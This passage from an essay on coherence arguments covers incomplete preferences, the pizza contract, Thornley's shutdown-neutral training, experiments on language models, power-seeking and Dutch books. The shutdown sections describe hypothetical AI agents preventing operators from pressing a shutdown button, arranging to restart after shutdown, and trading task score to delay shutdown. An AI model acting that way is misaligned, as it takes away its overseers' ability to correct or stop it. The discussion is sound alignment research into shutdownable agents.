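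These results hold for trees of any size and for any number of gaps. They answer a commenter's objection to Thornley that an agent with a gap barely differs from an expected-utility maximizer. But they concern losses by the agent's own standards, and an agent that can compare few options has few ways to lose by those standards.

### The pizza contract

John Wentworth and David Lorell think an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them. Wentworth had argued that incomplete preferences were harmless, but the AI safety researcher Nate Soares persuaded him otherwise. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell illustrate their argument with a pizza they have to share. Their utilities are as follows.

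| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David start with one pizza and get a few random offers to replace it with another. Each vetoes any swap to a pizza he doesn't prefer to the current one. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, because both do, but they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of those two. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom, even though swapping to anchovy and then to pepperoni would give them a pizza they both prefer.

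John and David could sign a contract before any offers arrive. John would promise not to veto mushroom-to-anchovy swaps, and David would promise not to veto anchovy-to-pepperoni swaps. As a pair, they would then rank sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, so their joint preferences would be complete.

The contract can be unfair if one kind of swap comes up more often. Suppose John's promise would move 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to anchovy, and David's would move 30 points from anchovy to pepperoni. David gains 0.10 × 2 from the first shift and loses 0.30 × 1 from the second, so he is worse off by 0.1 and won't sign. They can fix this by randomizing, so that David's promise takes effect with probability one third and moves only 10 points. The net effect is to move 10 points from mushroom to pepperoni, which raises each man's expected utility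 by 0.1.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that this works whenever a system prefers one state to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. Without such a trio, treating every lack of preference as indifference gives the system a utility function. They conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, because a system with them can better satisfy its original preferences by committing to more complete ones. They first raised the question about financial markets, where many traders with different goals might be expected to sign such contracts for profit.

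Petersen objects to the veto rule, under which the pair compare each offer only with the pizza they have and refuse it unless they prefer it. If they have mushroom and know that anchovy and then pepperoni will be on offer, Dynamic Strong Maximality has them reject the plan of keeping mushroom, since they prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They can accept anchovy on the way because they have no preference against it. They need no contract, and they still have a gap between anchovy and pepperoni.

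Wentworth and Lorell had themselves noticed how odd it is that their traders are short-sighted while trading but far-sighted when they sign the contract. They suggest that this could describe a system whose preferences a designer, evolution or a training process shapes in advance, which is a realistic case for AI. They also acknowledge that the traders may not find a contract they both like if they disagree about which offers are likely.

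Petersen's reply shows that preference gaps don't have to cause losses, but it is less convincing when the offers are random. A far-sighted pair would then reject the plan of always vetoing, because the contract gives both of them more expected utility. If they can also randomize between plans, the geometry behind the complete class theorem applies, with John's and David's utilities on the two axes. Any undominated plan maximizes w × (John's utility) + (1 − w) × (David's utility) for some weight w between 0 and 1. An observer can therefore describe a pair who follow such a plan as if they had a particular weight in mind, even if they had none.

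### Trammelling

One worry is that an agent with gaps in its preferences will end up acting as if it had none. This is called trammelling, and Petersen defines it as a shrinking of the set of acceptable options as a result of repeated choice.

Petersen argues, in a passage written with Eric Chen, that this doesn't happen when the agent knows what choices lie ahead. They imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but setting off for the water would have been just as acceptable. Petersen acknowledges that this part of his case is a conceptual argument and not a theorem.

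The case is different when a choice comes as a surprise. Suppose the egg's owner swaps for the album, believing that this is her last choice, and then someone offers her the egg alone. To avoid having thrown away a dollar, she has to keep the album. She now reliably chooses the album over the egg, although she has no preference between them. Petersen accepts that this is a form of trammelling, but proves that it doesn't occur if the surprise only adds new routes to the old outcomes.

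When new outcomes do appear, he proves a limit on how far trammelling can go. If the outcomes fall into classes, so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class and none in different classes, then the best outcome in each class always remains acceptable. With five classes, for example, the agent can still choose arbitrarily between at least five outcomes. The proof doesn't cover surprises combined with chance events.

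It also requires comparability to be transitive, which rules out many ordinary gaps. The egg's owner would presumably prefer the egg plus a million dollars to either the egg or the album, so she can compare that package with each of them, even though she can't compare them with each other. The pizza example also violates transitivity, because everyone likes sausage best. The limit therefore applies only to gaps where no improvement to an option would make the two comparable.

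Wentworth's more basic objection was that Petersen had moved all the trammelling to the start, when the agent picks a plan, and that from then on it behaves as if its preferences were complete. If an AI system picks a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button, it might prevent its operators from pressing it, and the fact that it could have picked another plan wouldn't make this any safer. Petersen replied that the agent's preferences haven't changed. If it picks B from A, A+ and B today, it may pick A+ from the same three tomorrow, which an agent that preferred B to A+ wouldn't do. They came closer to agreeing on what would settle the matter, which for Wentworth was whether a capable agent would keep refusing to spend resources on crossing the gap.

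Another commenter suggested a case in which the agent would cross a gap. Suppose the owner has only the egg, and can swap it for the album and then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. If she foresees both swaps, she won't keep the egg alone, so she has to give it up for something she can't compare with it. An AI system might likewise let itself be switched off after arranging to restart in a better position. Petersen answered that the album and the egg plus a dollar are both acceptable endings, so she has no reason to favour one over the other. That's true, but she still has to make the first swap. Dynamic Strong Maximality alone therefore doesn't stop an agent from steering across a gap. Petersen agreed that controlling shutdown takes the further requirements in Thornley's proposal, but he had not yet worked out how an agent that met all of them would behave.

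### Gaps and lotteries

Gaps in an agent's preferences cause a separate difficulty when outcomes are uncertain. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, describes a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. She has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two oranges for four apples, and likewise for trading two apples for four oranges. Suppose she can enter a lottery that gives her one of these trades, each with probability 1/2. On average she gains one apple and one orange, which she would certainly like. Should she prefer the lottery to what she has?

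If she goes by averages, she should take the lottery. Economists often represent incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, and say that someone prefers one option to another when every function in the set gives it a higher expected utility. Suppose her functions are wa + (1 − w)o, where a and o are the changes in apples and oranges and w ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. The trade for apples is worth 6w − 2, which is negative at w = 0.2 and positive at w = 0.8, so she has a gap. The trade for oranges is worth 4 − 6w, which also changes sign, so she has a gap there too. But the lottery has an expected utility of 1 for every w, so she prefers it to not trading.

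Lederman finds this hard to accept, because the agent will receive only one of the lottery's two outcomes, and she prefers neither to what she already had. His principle of Negative Dominance says that if someone strictly prefers one lottery to another, she must strictly prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Every plausible theory of complete preferences satisfies it. Lederman proves that if an agent's preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence, given some other plausible assumptions. He keeps Negative Dominance, gives up Independence, and shows that such a theory is consistent.

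Petersen's theorems about uncertainty use sets of utility functions, so his agents compare lotteries by average utility and violate Negative Dominance. Nobody can pump the fruit consumer for violating it, since she never ends up with something she likes less than what she started with. Following Negative Dominance looks riskier if the lottery comes up often. Playing 100 independent rounds would leave her with more apples and more oranges than she started with more than 99.9% of the time, but if she follows Negative Dominance, she has no preference for playing any single round. She can still prefer playing all 100, since together they have outcomes she strictly prefers, but only if she considers them as a package.

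Another conflict arises from what philosophers call opaque sweetening. Someone tosses a coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box offers the same chances of an egg or an album as the right one, plus a dollar, so a principle called Stochastic Dominance requires the owner to prefer it. But she has no preference between the egg plus a dollar and the album, or between the album plus a dollar and the egg. However the coin landed, then, she has no preference between the contents of the two boxes, so a rival principle, Statewise Maximality, permits her not to prefer the left box.

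Francis and Gustafsson defend Stochastic Dominance in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Among other things, they reject an argument based on what an agent would want if she had full information. Stochastic Dominance seems the better principle for a capable agent to follow. Someone who picked boxes arbitrarily for years would collect about as many eggs and albums as someone who always took the left one, but only about half as many dollars. Lederman's theory also respects Stochastic Dominance, so an agent can reject Independence without having to forgo those dollars.

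### Agents that neither seek nor resist shutdown

Thornley wanted agents to have incomplete preferences so that they would not try to control whether their shutdown buttons are pressed. In 2024 he proved a theorem about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the theorem's assumptions, which include transitive preferences, backward induction and no concern about tampering with the button for its own sake. Such an agent will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to cause it if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed. An agent with complete preferences can avoid both only by being exactly indifferent, and a slight improvement on either side would end that indifference, but an agent with a preferential gap would still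 have no preference after the improvement.

Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Such an agent would prefer doing a job well to doing it badly in the same amount of time, but would lack a preference between any two trajectories of different lengths. Thornley (2025) proves in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that this, together with other conditions, makes the agent neutral, meaning that it never gives up anything it values to shift probability between trajectory lengths.

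The training method comes from *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), by Thornley, Roman and colleagues. The agent faces the same situation many times. Its reward depends on how close it came to the best possible result for the trajectory length it chose, and shrinks if it has already chosen that length often. The agent therefore gets the most reward by varying the length and doing as well as it can each time.

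In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied this to four language models and to neural networks that collect coins in a grid, where pressing a button delays shutdown. They measured neutrality on a scale where an even split between two lengths scores 1, a 70–30 split scores 0.88 and always choosing the same length scores 0. They measured usefulness as the agent's score as a share of the best possible score for the length it chose. The coin collectors scored about 0.75 on neutrality, compared with 0 for agents with an ordinary reward. In new grids, they scored 0.74 on usefulness, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the two ordinary training algorithms.

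The language models chose between options such as shutting down early with a stronger or weaker analysis, or later with a stronger or weaker one.

| Model | Neutrality, untrained | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward | Usefulness, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.995 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.998 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.990 |
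| gpt-oss-20b | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.993 |

Cullen and colleagues count any random choice between two options as a lack of preference, though indifference or noise could also produce random choices. But when two pieces of work were the same length, the models almost always chose the stronger one, so they weren't choosing at random in general. The scores offered also varied between prompts, which makes exact indifference an unlikely explanation.

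A harder test measured whether the models would sacrifice score to influence when they shut down, a kind of choice they had not seen in training. In one example, a model writing a legal brief has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can put effort into raising the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but its scores then fall to 1 and 7. This trade raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximizes expected score makes it, while a neutral model refuses because it would score lower whether the shutdown came early or late. Compared with ordinary training, the new reward reduced the share of answers that made such trades by 5 to 20 percentage points, and by 17 to 27 points on a version where the trade brought little benefit.

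Those figures date from 7 October 2026, when the team replaced its earlier language-model results. An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* had reported near-perfect neutrality and usefulness for two smaller models, but the order of the options explained part of those results. The new experiments randomized the order and let the models reason before answering. The models are still small and choose only between written descriptions of shutdown, and a drop of 5 points falls far short of guaranteeing that an agent never accepts a loss to influence shutdown.

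Thorstad doubts that the approach's benefits justify its drawbacks. In his example, an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or press a button that gives it three more steps and collect both available coins. A neutral agent presses the button only half the time, and it would do the same if the extra steps brought a thousand coins. It would still get a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares it only with agents that had the same amount of time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected total score is closer to what people normally mean by usefulness, but maximizing it would require the agent to prefer the longer trajectory. The missed coins are a loss to whoever wanted them, though not by the neutral agent's own preferences.

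## What coherence would predict about behaviour, and what might produce it

The coin collectors that Cullen and colleagues trained count as having incomplete preferences because the researchers decided in advance to compare coins and trajectory lengths. If an outcome is instead everything that happens in a run, down to each step, the same agents maximize a utility function, and so does everything else. That threatens the premise Bales added to the coherence argument, that knowing a system behaves as an expected-utility maximizer helps people predict what it will do.

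### The twitching robot

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in 2018. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) retells it with a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. If the creature's utility function assigns 1 to the history it actually produces and 0 to every other history, then it maximizes its utility by twitching.

If chance affects what happens, the construction needs a small change. Let π(h) be the movement the creature makes after the world has gone through history h. A complete history gets utility 1 if the creature made the movement π(h) at every point in it, and 0 otherwise. Following π has an expected utility of 1 whatever the odds, and a single departure reduces the utility to 0. The same construction works for any policy, including doing nothing.

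The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem permits this because it takes the set of outcomes as given, and an outcome can be a whole history, such as a sequence of trades that EJT's ice-cream buyer might care about.

Shah concluded that coherence arguments don't show that advanced AI will be goal-directed, meaning roughly that it will consistently do whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his case to two premises, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It accepts the case as sound but argues that it misses a connection between maximizing utility and being goal-directed. The drives that worried Omohundro don't follow for the twitching creature. It has no use for extra energy, and if it doesn't in fact protect itself, then under the constructed function it would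 lose all its utility by doing so.

### What gives coherence content

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* avoids the problem by rewarding only the agent's final state. Without that restriction, one could reward each step of any policy heavily enough to outweigh whatever comes later.

Suppose a robot can finish its round in the kitchen or the hall. It goes to the kitchen when it starts in the garden and to the hall when it starts in the garage, though it could reach either room from either place. If only the final room matters, the robot must be indifferent between the two. Now suppose that reaching the kitchen uses two units of battery charge from the garden and one from the garage, while reaching the hall uses one from the garden and two from the garage. The robot starts with a full battery each time, so it always finishes with less charge than if it had chosen the other room. If it prefers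 to finish with more charge, no utility function over the final room and the final charge fits its choices. An observer can then conclude that the robot is incoherent, but only by assuming that it cares about rooms and charge and not about the route.

Limiting the complexity of the utility function also gives coherence more predictive content. A robot that twitches left or right once a second for an hour can produce 2^3600 different sequences, and for each of them some utility function ranks that sequence alone at the top. But there are fewer than 2^101 descriptions of up to 100 binary digits. If each utility function has only one top-ranked sequence, functions that short can account for only a tiny fraction of the sequences. A list of the right twitch for every moment is as long as the behaviour it describes, so nobody can use it to predict the next twitch. "Win at chess" is short and helps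 predict moves in positions nobody has seen before.

The axioms don't favour short functions, though, and a function's length depends on the language used to describe it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that researchers typically need further assumptions, such as limits on the space of utility functions, to derive much about how a utility maximizer will behave.

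### Ngo's doubts about real systems

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, went further than Shah. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), he pointed out that the preferences in the theorem are hypothetical and belong to a single moment. Only one of the possible outcomes occurs, so nobody can watch the agent choose among all of them. Yudkowsky's forecast, by contrast, is about what people will see an agent do over time. That requires a different definition of coherence, and Ngo tried two.

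In the first, an outcome is the state of the world at an instant. Each state s has a fixed value r(s), and its total utility also counts the best that can follow from it:

V(s) = r(s) + max E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the agent's available actions. An agent is coherent if some such function fits all its choices. A traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco is incoherent by this definition, if she could have stayed put. In the second definition, an outcome is the entire history of the universe. The traveller may then have wanted the round trip, and no behaviour is ever incoherent.

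No coherence theorem requires an agent to care about states rather than histories, and many sensible goals concern histories. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world may never show whether she has succeeded, since records can disappear or be false. Shah suggested to him the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing she had played the rest. Most people also care to some extent about how they achieve things, for instance whether they break a promise to do so.

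Ngo also doubted that the first definition could show anyone to be incoherent. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is a little older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the trip, so she isn't in the same state as when she left. People ignore such details when they judge each other's coherence. If someone turned down an ice cream and accepted the same offer a second later, Ngo would take it as evidence of incoherence, even though she would by then remember refusing. But the axioms allow an agent to care enormously about a memory, or about the exact timing of rustling leaves.

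He concluded that the forecast has content only relative to the features of the world that people consider important, and preferred to talk about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective. He later added a note that he was no longer confident in his two definitions but still stood by the broad argument.

The objection about memories is weaker for software than for travellers. A developer can restore an AI system to exactly the same state, memories included, and offer it different options each time. If it reliably picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, differences in memory can't explain the cycle. Someone could still say that it values tea picked over coffee differently from tea turned down for juice, so the tester has to judge what the system cares about. This is often easy. A company that uses an AI system to buy supplies wants supplies and money, so it can check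 whether the system wastes either.

### Predictions without knowing the goals

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks what people can predict about an agent if they know that it maximizes expected utility but not what it wants. He represents this ignorance by drawing the agent's utility function at random, favouring no outcome in advance and ruling out no function. Earlier theorems about power-seeking assumed more, for example that the agent maximizes a sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less.

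We can sometimes predict an agent's choice without knowing its preferences. Suppose one door leads to a choice between outcomes A and B, and another leads only to C. If all we know is that the agent ranks the outcomes without ties, each is equally likely to be its favourite, so it takes the first door with probability 2/3. Tarsney finds some truth of this kind in the claim that power is useful for most goals.

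This prediction works only in some cases. If the first door leads to A or B and the second to C or D, the agent is equally likely to choose either. Tarsney argues that no measure of power that is useful for most goals can rank all the options an agent might face, so an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals often can't predict what it will choose. He expects predictions to be better for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. That fits the example with doors, since a door that leaves every outcome open is at least as good as any other, whatever the agent wants.

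This doesn't justify inferring power-seeking from coherence. If every history of twitches is a separate outcome, twitching left and twitching right leave equally many histories open, so a random utility function is equally likely to favour either. Tarsney also treats expected-utility maximization as a substantive assumption and is sceptical of the argument that optimization will produce it.

### Self-modification

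Grace replies to Shah that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, as long as it makes some behaviour more likely. She adds that an agent may be incoherent even when an observer can describe its behaviour as coherent, because coherence depends on the agent's actual preferences and beliefs. An agent could reform itself to become coherent, its makers or a selection process could make it coherent, or coherent agents could outcompete incoherent ones. Grace works out only the first of these.

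Her example is an assistant that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the original $5 deal. If the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and to have money, but weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change, because it prefers money to nothing and is giving money away for nothing. An observer could instead explain the same behaviour by saying that the assistant likes agreeing to things.

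Grace uses the example of two couples in parked cars to show that different preferences can produce the same behaviour. One couple is happy there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and is more likely to drive off once they settle the argument.

Self-modification can therefore remove a conflict among an agent's preferences only if the agent can find the conflict, cares about it and can make changes. An agent that consistently values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days has no conflict to find. Grace expects an agent that does reform to end up with preferences close to its original ones. If it used to treat a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on about twelve, and is very unlikely to start caring about an exact sequence of trades. It will also waste less effort. A company that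 keeps switching between three chief executives with different plans spends much of its effort undoing earlier work, and an agent that stops working against itself in this way will usually pursue its goals more forcefully. Grace therefore thinks that the pressure towards coherence is also a pressure towards goal-directedness, and at least weakly towards risk.

Grace notes that the pressure towards coherence can't be overwhelming, because people still have Allais preferences after hundreds of thousands of years. Ngo objected in a comment on her essay that a stronger probabilistic case for coherence wouldn't supply what was missing, since Shah had shown that any agent counts as maximizing expected utility if this is defined by behaviour. Grace's appeal to internal preferences is an answer to that objection, but it requires an account of what counts as a preference in a machine, and she admits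 she doesn't fully have one.

She also came to doubt whether an incoherent agent has more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent. Someone might pay a penny to trade through a cycle of pizza toppings and end with the slice he started with. He dislikes losing the penny, but he liked each swap. It is unclear why he should reform because of the penny and ignore the swaps.

Grace sharpens the puzzle with an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. This makes it implicitly indifferent between $1 and $2. If it values a loaf of bread at $2, the loaf is worth both one apple and two apples. The inconsistency can spread in this way until the agent values everything equally, including coherence and incoherence. Grace observes that slightly incoherent people don't seem to regard themselves as indifferent between everything and seem to become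 more coherent over time, but she was looking for an argument that would also apply to an alien mind.

Whether the agent has a reason to change probably depends on how it evaluates plans. It has one if it compares the end results directly, because it then sees the same slice with and without a penny, but not if it goes by its preference at each swap. An agent that plans ahead is more likely to compare end results, but that is due to its design rather than its incoherence.

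### Training on reward

Training changes an agent's behaviour using the developer's score, which determines what counts as a mistake, so the agent doesn't have to notice the mistake itself. If Grace's Tuesday agent buys its owner a red ball for $15 because it is Tuesday, when she refuses to pay $13 for one, the agent has no inner conflict, but the owner has a reason to correct it.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward. A developer who rewards only the final result, and subtracts reward for time or money spent, will tend to train away pointless loops. The twitching robot is also unlikely in practice, because developers seldom reward an arbitrary sequence of twitches. But training does little to remove inconsistencies that don't reduce the reward or that show up only in situations it didn't include. The reward also doesn't necessarily become the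 agent's goal. Levine notes that trained agents often don't pursue the reward once deployed, especially where conditions differ from training, and that nobody has a theory that predicts what an agent will pursue based on its training.

Developers can also reward something other than results. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes training systems to follow absolute rules, such as a rule against killing, that no amount of good can outweigh. Almost any act carries some risk of killing someone, so the agent uses rounding to ignore small risks. It multiplies the weight of each possible violation by its probability, adds the results and rounds the total. It then picks the act with the best rounded total and breaks ties by expected value. If a killing has a weight of −1 and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.1, a 1% risk of killing rounds to 0, while a 50% risk still counts as −0.5.

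Such an agent violates Independence. Barrington imagines Ronnie pointing a 100-chamber revolver at Amber. One chamber is loaded, and Ronnie doesn't know which.

| | Chamber 1 is loaded (1%) | Another chamber is loaded (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ronnie pulls the trigger | Amber dies | Amber gets a fright |
| He doesn't pull | Many other people die | Nothing happens |

Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. If he knew chamber 1 was loaded, he would have a duty not to pull. If he knew it wasn't, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. But he doesn't know, he rounds the 1% risk down to zero, and pulling may save many lives, so he pulls.

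Barrington describes two ways to train such a system. One is to penalize unacceptable risks even when they turn out well. A medical system that prescribes a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient would lose reward even if the patient recovered. The other is to train one module to maximize reward and a second to veto its riskier proposals, so that the first learns to propose only what the second will allow.

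Barrington argues that training of this kind gives the system no incentive to abandon its rules, because in the cases where following them looks like a loss, breaking them would lose reward. A version of the upfront pump supports his argument but also reveals a drawback. Suppose someone will tell Ronnie whether chamber 1 is loaded unless he pays $100. Once he knows, he won't pull, whether or not it is loaded, so if he now wants to pull, he has a reason to pay to stay ignorant. A system trained on Barrington's reward would score best by paying, so training wouldn't stop it from paying, and the exploiter could keep taking its money.

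Other weaknesses are more practical. If Ronnie spun the cylinder and pulled the trigger 100 times, with a 1% risk each time, the chance of killing someone would be about 63%. Barrington would have the agent round more finely after it has taken risks. He also expects a system to look for loopholes in its duties, so developers would have to specify those duties precisely. His case is an argument and not an experiment, but it does show that reward training needn't aim to produce outcome maximizers. A system trained with the first method may still maximize expected reward, but the reward depends on the risks it took as well as on the result, much as the musician's satisfaction depends on having played the whole song.

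### Competition and exploitation

Rivals and exploiters affect what an agent has, regardless of what it prefers. *Agency and Coherence* describes a population of replicators, each with random reflexes that change one situation into another. Some change situation A into B, B into C, and C back into A. If those changes use energy, the replicators caught in this cycle should leave fewer descendants, even though none of them has noticed a problem. This kind of selection doesn't remove harmless inconsistencies. Grace therefore expects competition to favour coherence in how agents value the resources they need to survive, but not necessarily in everything else they value.

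Competition can also protect incoherent agents. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Laibson and Yariv (2007) on how competitive markets shield people whose preferences violate expected utility, and von Widekind (2008) on how such preferences can be evolutionarily stable. A market could protect such people by making exploiters compete with each other. If two deans wanted the academic's $20, each could undercut the other until the fee was close to nothing.

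Coherence also has drawbacks, partly because finding the best choice can take a great deal of computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report Bales's argument that behaving as an expected-utility maximizer can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits. Whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks depends on how often exploitation happens. Suppose an AI buyer makes 10,000 small purchases a day, and checking each one for consistency with the rest costs a cent, or $100 a day in total. If, without the checks, someone exploits the buyer's inconsistencies to take $20 once a month, the buyer loses less than a dollar a day.

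The rate of exploitation can change, though. A developer may run a million copies of the same buyer, and a money pump that works on one copy will probably work on the others, so whoever finds it has a strong incentive to keep using it. The developer then has a strong incentive to stop it, but can do so by blocking the particular trades or capping the buyer's spending, without changing the rest of its preferences.

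## What theory requires of beliefs when reasoning is limited

An agent can lose money because its beliefs conflict, even if its preferences are perfectly coherent. The arguments for coherent beliefs resemble the money-pump arguments, but they set a standard that no agent with limited time can fully meet.

### Dutch books

Suppose an agent is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. A bookmaker sells one ticket that pays $1 if it rains and another that pays $1 if it doesn't. The agent values each ticket at 60 cents, so it buys both for $1.20. One ticket pays $1, so the agent loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If it were 40% confident of each, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the agent for 80 cents and collect $1.

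The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing. An agent with coherent beliefs is safe from this kind of loss. By its own probabilities, every bet it accepts has an expected gain of at least zero, so the bets together do too. That would be impossible if they lost money in every case.

The argument assumes that the agent values money in proportion to the amount, judges each ticket separately, and buys and sells at the same price. An agent that pays at most 40 cents for either ticket and sells neither for less than 60 cents can't be exploited with these tickets, because it pays at most 80 cents for the pair and receives at least $1.20 for selling it. Such an agent has a preferential gap between a ticket and 50 cents, and no single number represents its confidence in rain.

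### Accuracy

Another argument for coherence relies on how accurate beliefs are as estimates of the truth, rather than on betting. One measure of inaccuracy is squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the agent's confidence in each statement and that statement's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false).

| Confidence in rain, in no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
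| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

The agent with 0.6 and 0.6 would be more accurate, whether or not it rains, if it switched to 0.5 and 0.5. Any incoherent pair of beliefs about rain can be improved in a similar way. On a graph with confidence in rain on one axis and confidence in no rain on the other, the truth is at (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't, and the coherent beliefs lie on the straight line between those points. An agent off the line gets closer to both ends by moving to the nearest point on it. An agent already on the line can get closer to one end only by moving away from the other.

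The result depends on the measure. If we add up the differences without squaring them, both (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5) have a total error of 1 whether or not it rains, so neither is better. Defenders of the argument usually restrict it to strictly proper scoring rules, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* notes. Under these rules, an agent with coherent beliefs always expects its own beliefs to score better than any others. Unsquared error isn't strictly proper, since someone who is 90% confident of rain would expect a better score by claiming to be certain.

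On a dry day, though, the coherent forecaster with 0.9 and 0.1 does far worse than the incoherent one with 0.6 and 0.6.

### Updating on evidence

The standard rule for changing beliefs is conditionalization. When an agent learns E, its new probability for A should be its old probability for A and E together, divided by its old probability for E. Suppose an agent gives a cloudy morning a probability of 0.5, and a cloudy morning followed by rain a probability of 0.3. If it sees that the morning is cloudy, its probability for rain should become 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

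The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch book against agents that plan to do otherwise. Suppose this agent plans to be only 50% confident of rain if it sees clouds, and the bookmaker knows this. Tonight he sells the agent a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if it rains, with a full refund if the morning isn't cloudy. The agent also bets him 5 cents at even odds that the morning will be cloudy. Both bets are fair by the agent's present beliefs. If the morning is cloudy, the agent sells the ticket back for 50 cents, so it loses 10 cents on the ticket and wins 5 cents on the other bet. If the morning isn't cloudy, the agent gets its refund and loses the 5-cent bet. Either way, it loses 5 cents overall.

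*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) makes clear that this argument is about plans. If the agent had no plan, the bookmaker wouldn't know which bets to offer tonight. Dmitri Gallow adds in a 2019 PhilArchive abstract that the underlying theorems need substantial assumptions about what evidence the agent might receive.

None of these results requires preferences to be coherent, as EJT noted about Dutch books. The academic who swaps contracts in a circle could have perfectly coherent beliefs, because neither the betting arguments nor the accuracy arguments restrict how she ranks professorships.

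### Why no finite reasoner can comply

The probability axioms require an agent to give every logical truth a probability of 1, including those it hasn't proved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent agent is at least as confident of a conclusion as of what it follows from, so it must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the agent must be certain that it's false. A confidence of 10% seems sensible for someone who hasn't worked out the digit, but it is incoherent in both cases.

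A bookmaker can exploit this by working out the digit himself. If it is a 7, he buys a ticket on it from the agent for 10 cents and collects $1. To be safe from every such bet, the agent would have to know every logical truth, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

More computing time wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a program always gave an answer, with probability 1 for every statement that arithmetic can prove and probability 0 for every statement it can disprove. The program would then separate all the provable statements from all the disprovable ones, and logicians have shown that no program can do this.

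Practical problems with only finitely many possibilities can also be too hard. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in more than a billion ways. A belief network stores probabilities for them compactly by recording which facts depend directly on which others. But Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that calculating exact probabilities from such networks is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method that always works.

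Encoding a logic puzzle in a network shows why. Each unknown in the puzzle is represented by a fair coin toss, and one more variable is true when the tosses satisfy all the puzzle's conditions. The probability that this variable is true is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who can calculate that probability can also tell whether the puzzle is solvable.

According to CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*, Dagum and Luby showed in 1993 that approximate inference is also NP-hard, so approximation doesn't always help. These are worst-case results, and some kinds of network allow much faster calculation. But they support the general point in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that we shouldn't expect estimates made with limited computation to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation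 too. So if coherence includes logical omniscience, nothing can force a real system to be fully coherent, and the question is how close it can get.

### Degrees of incoherence

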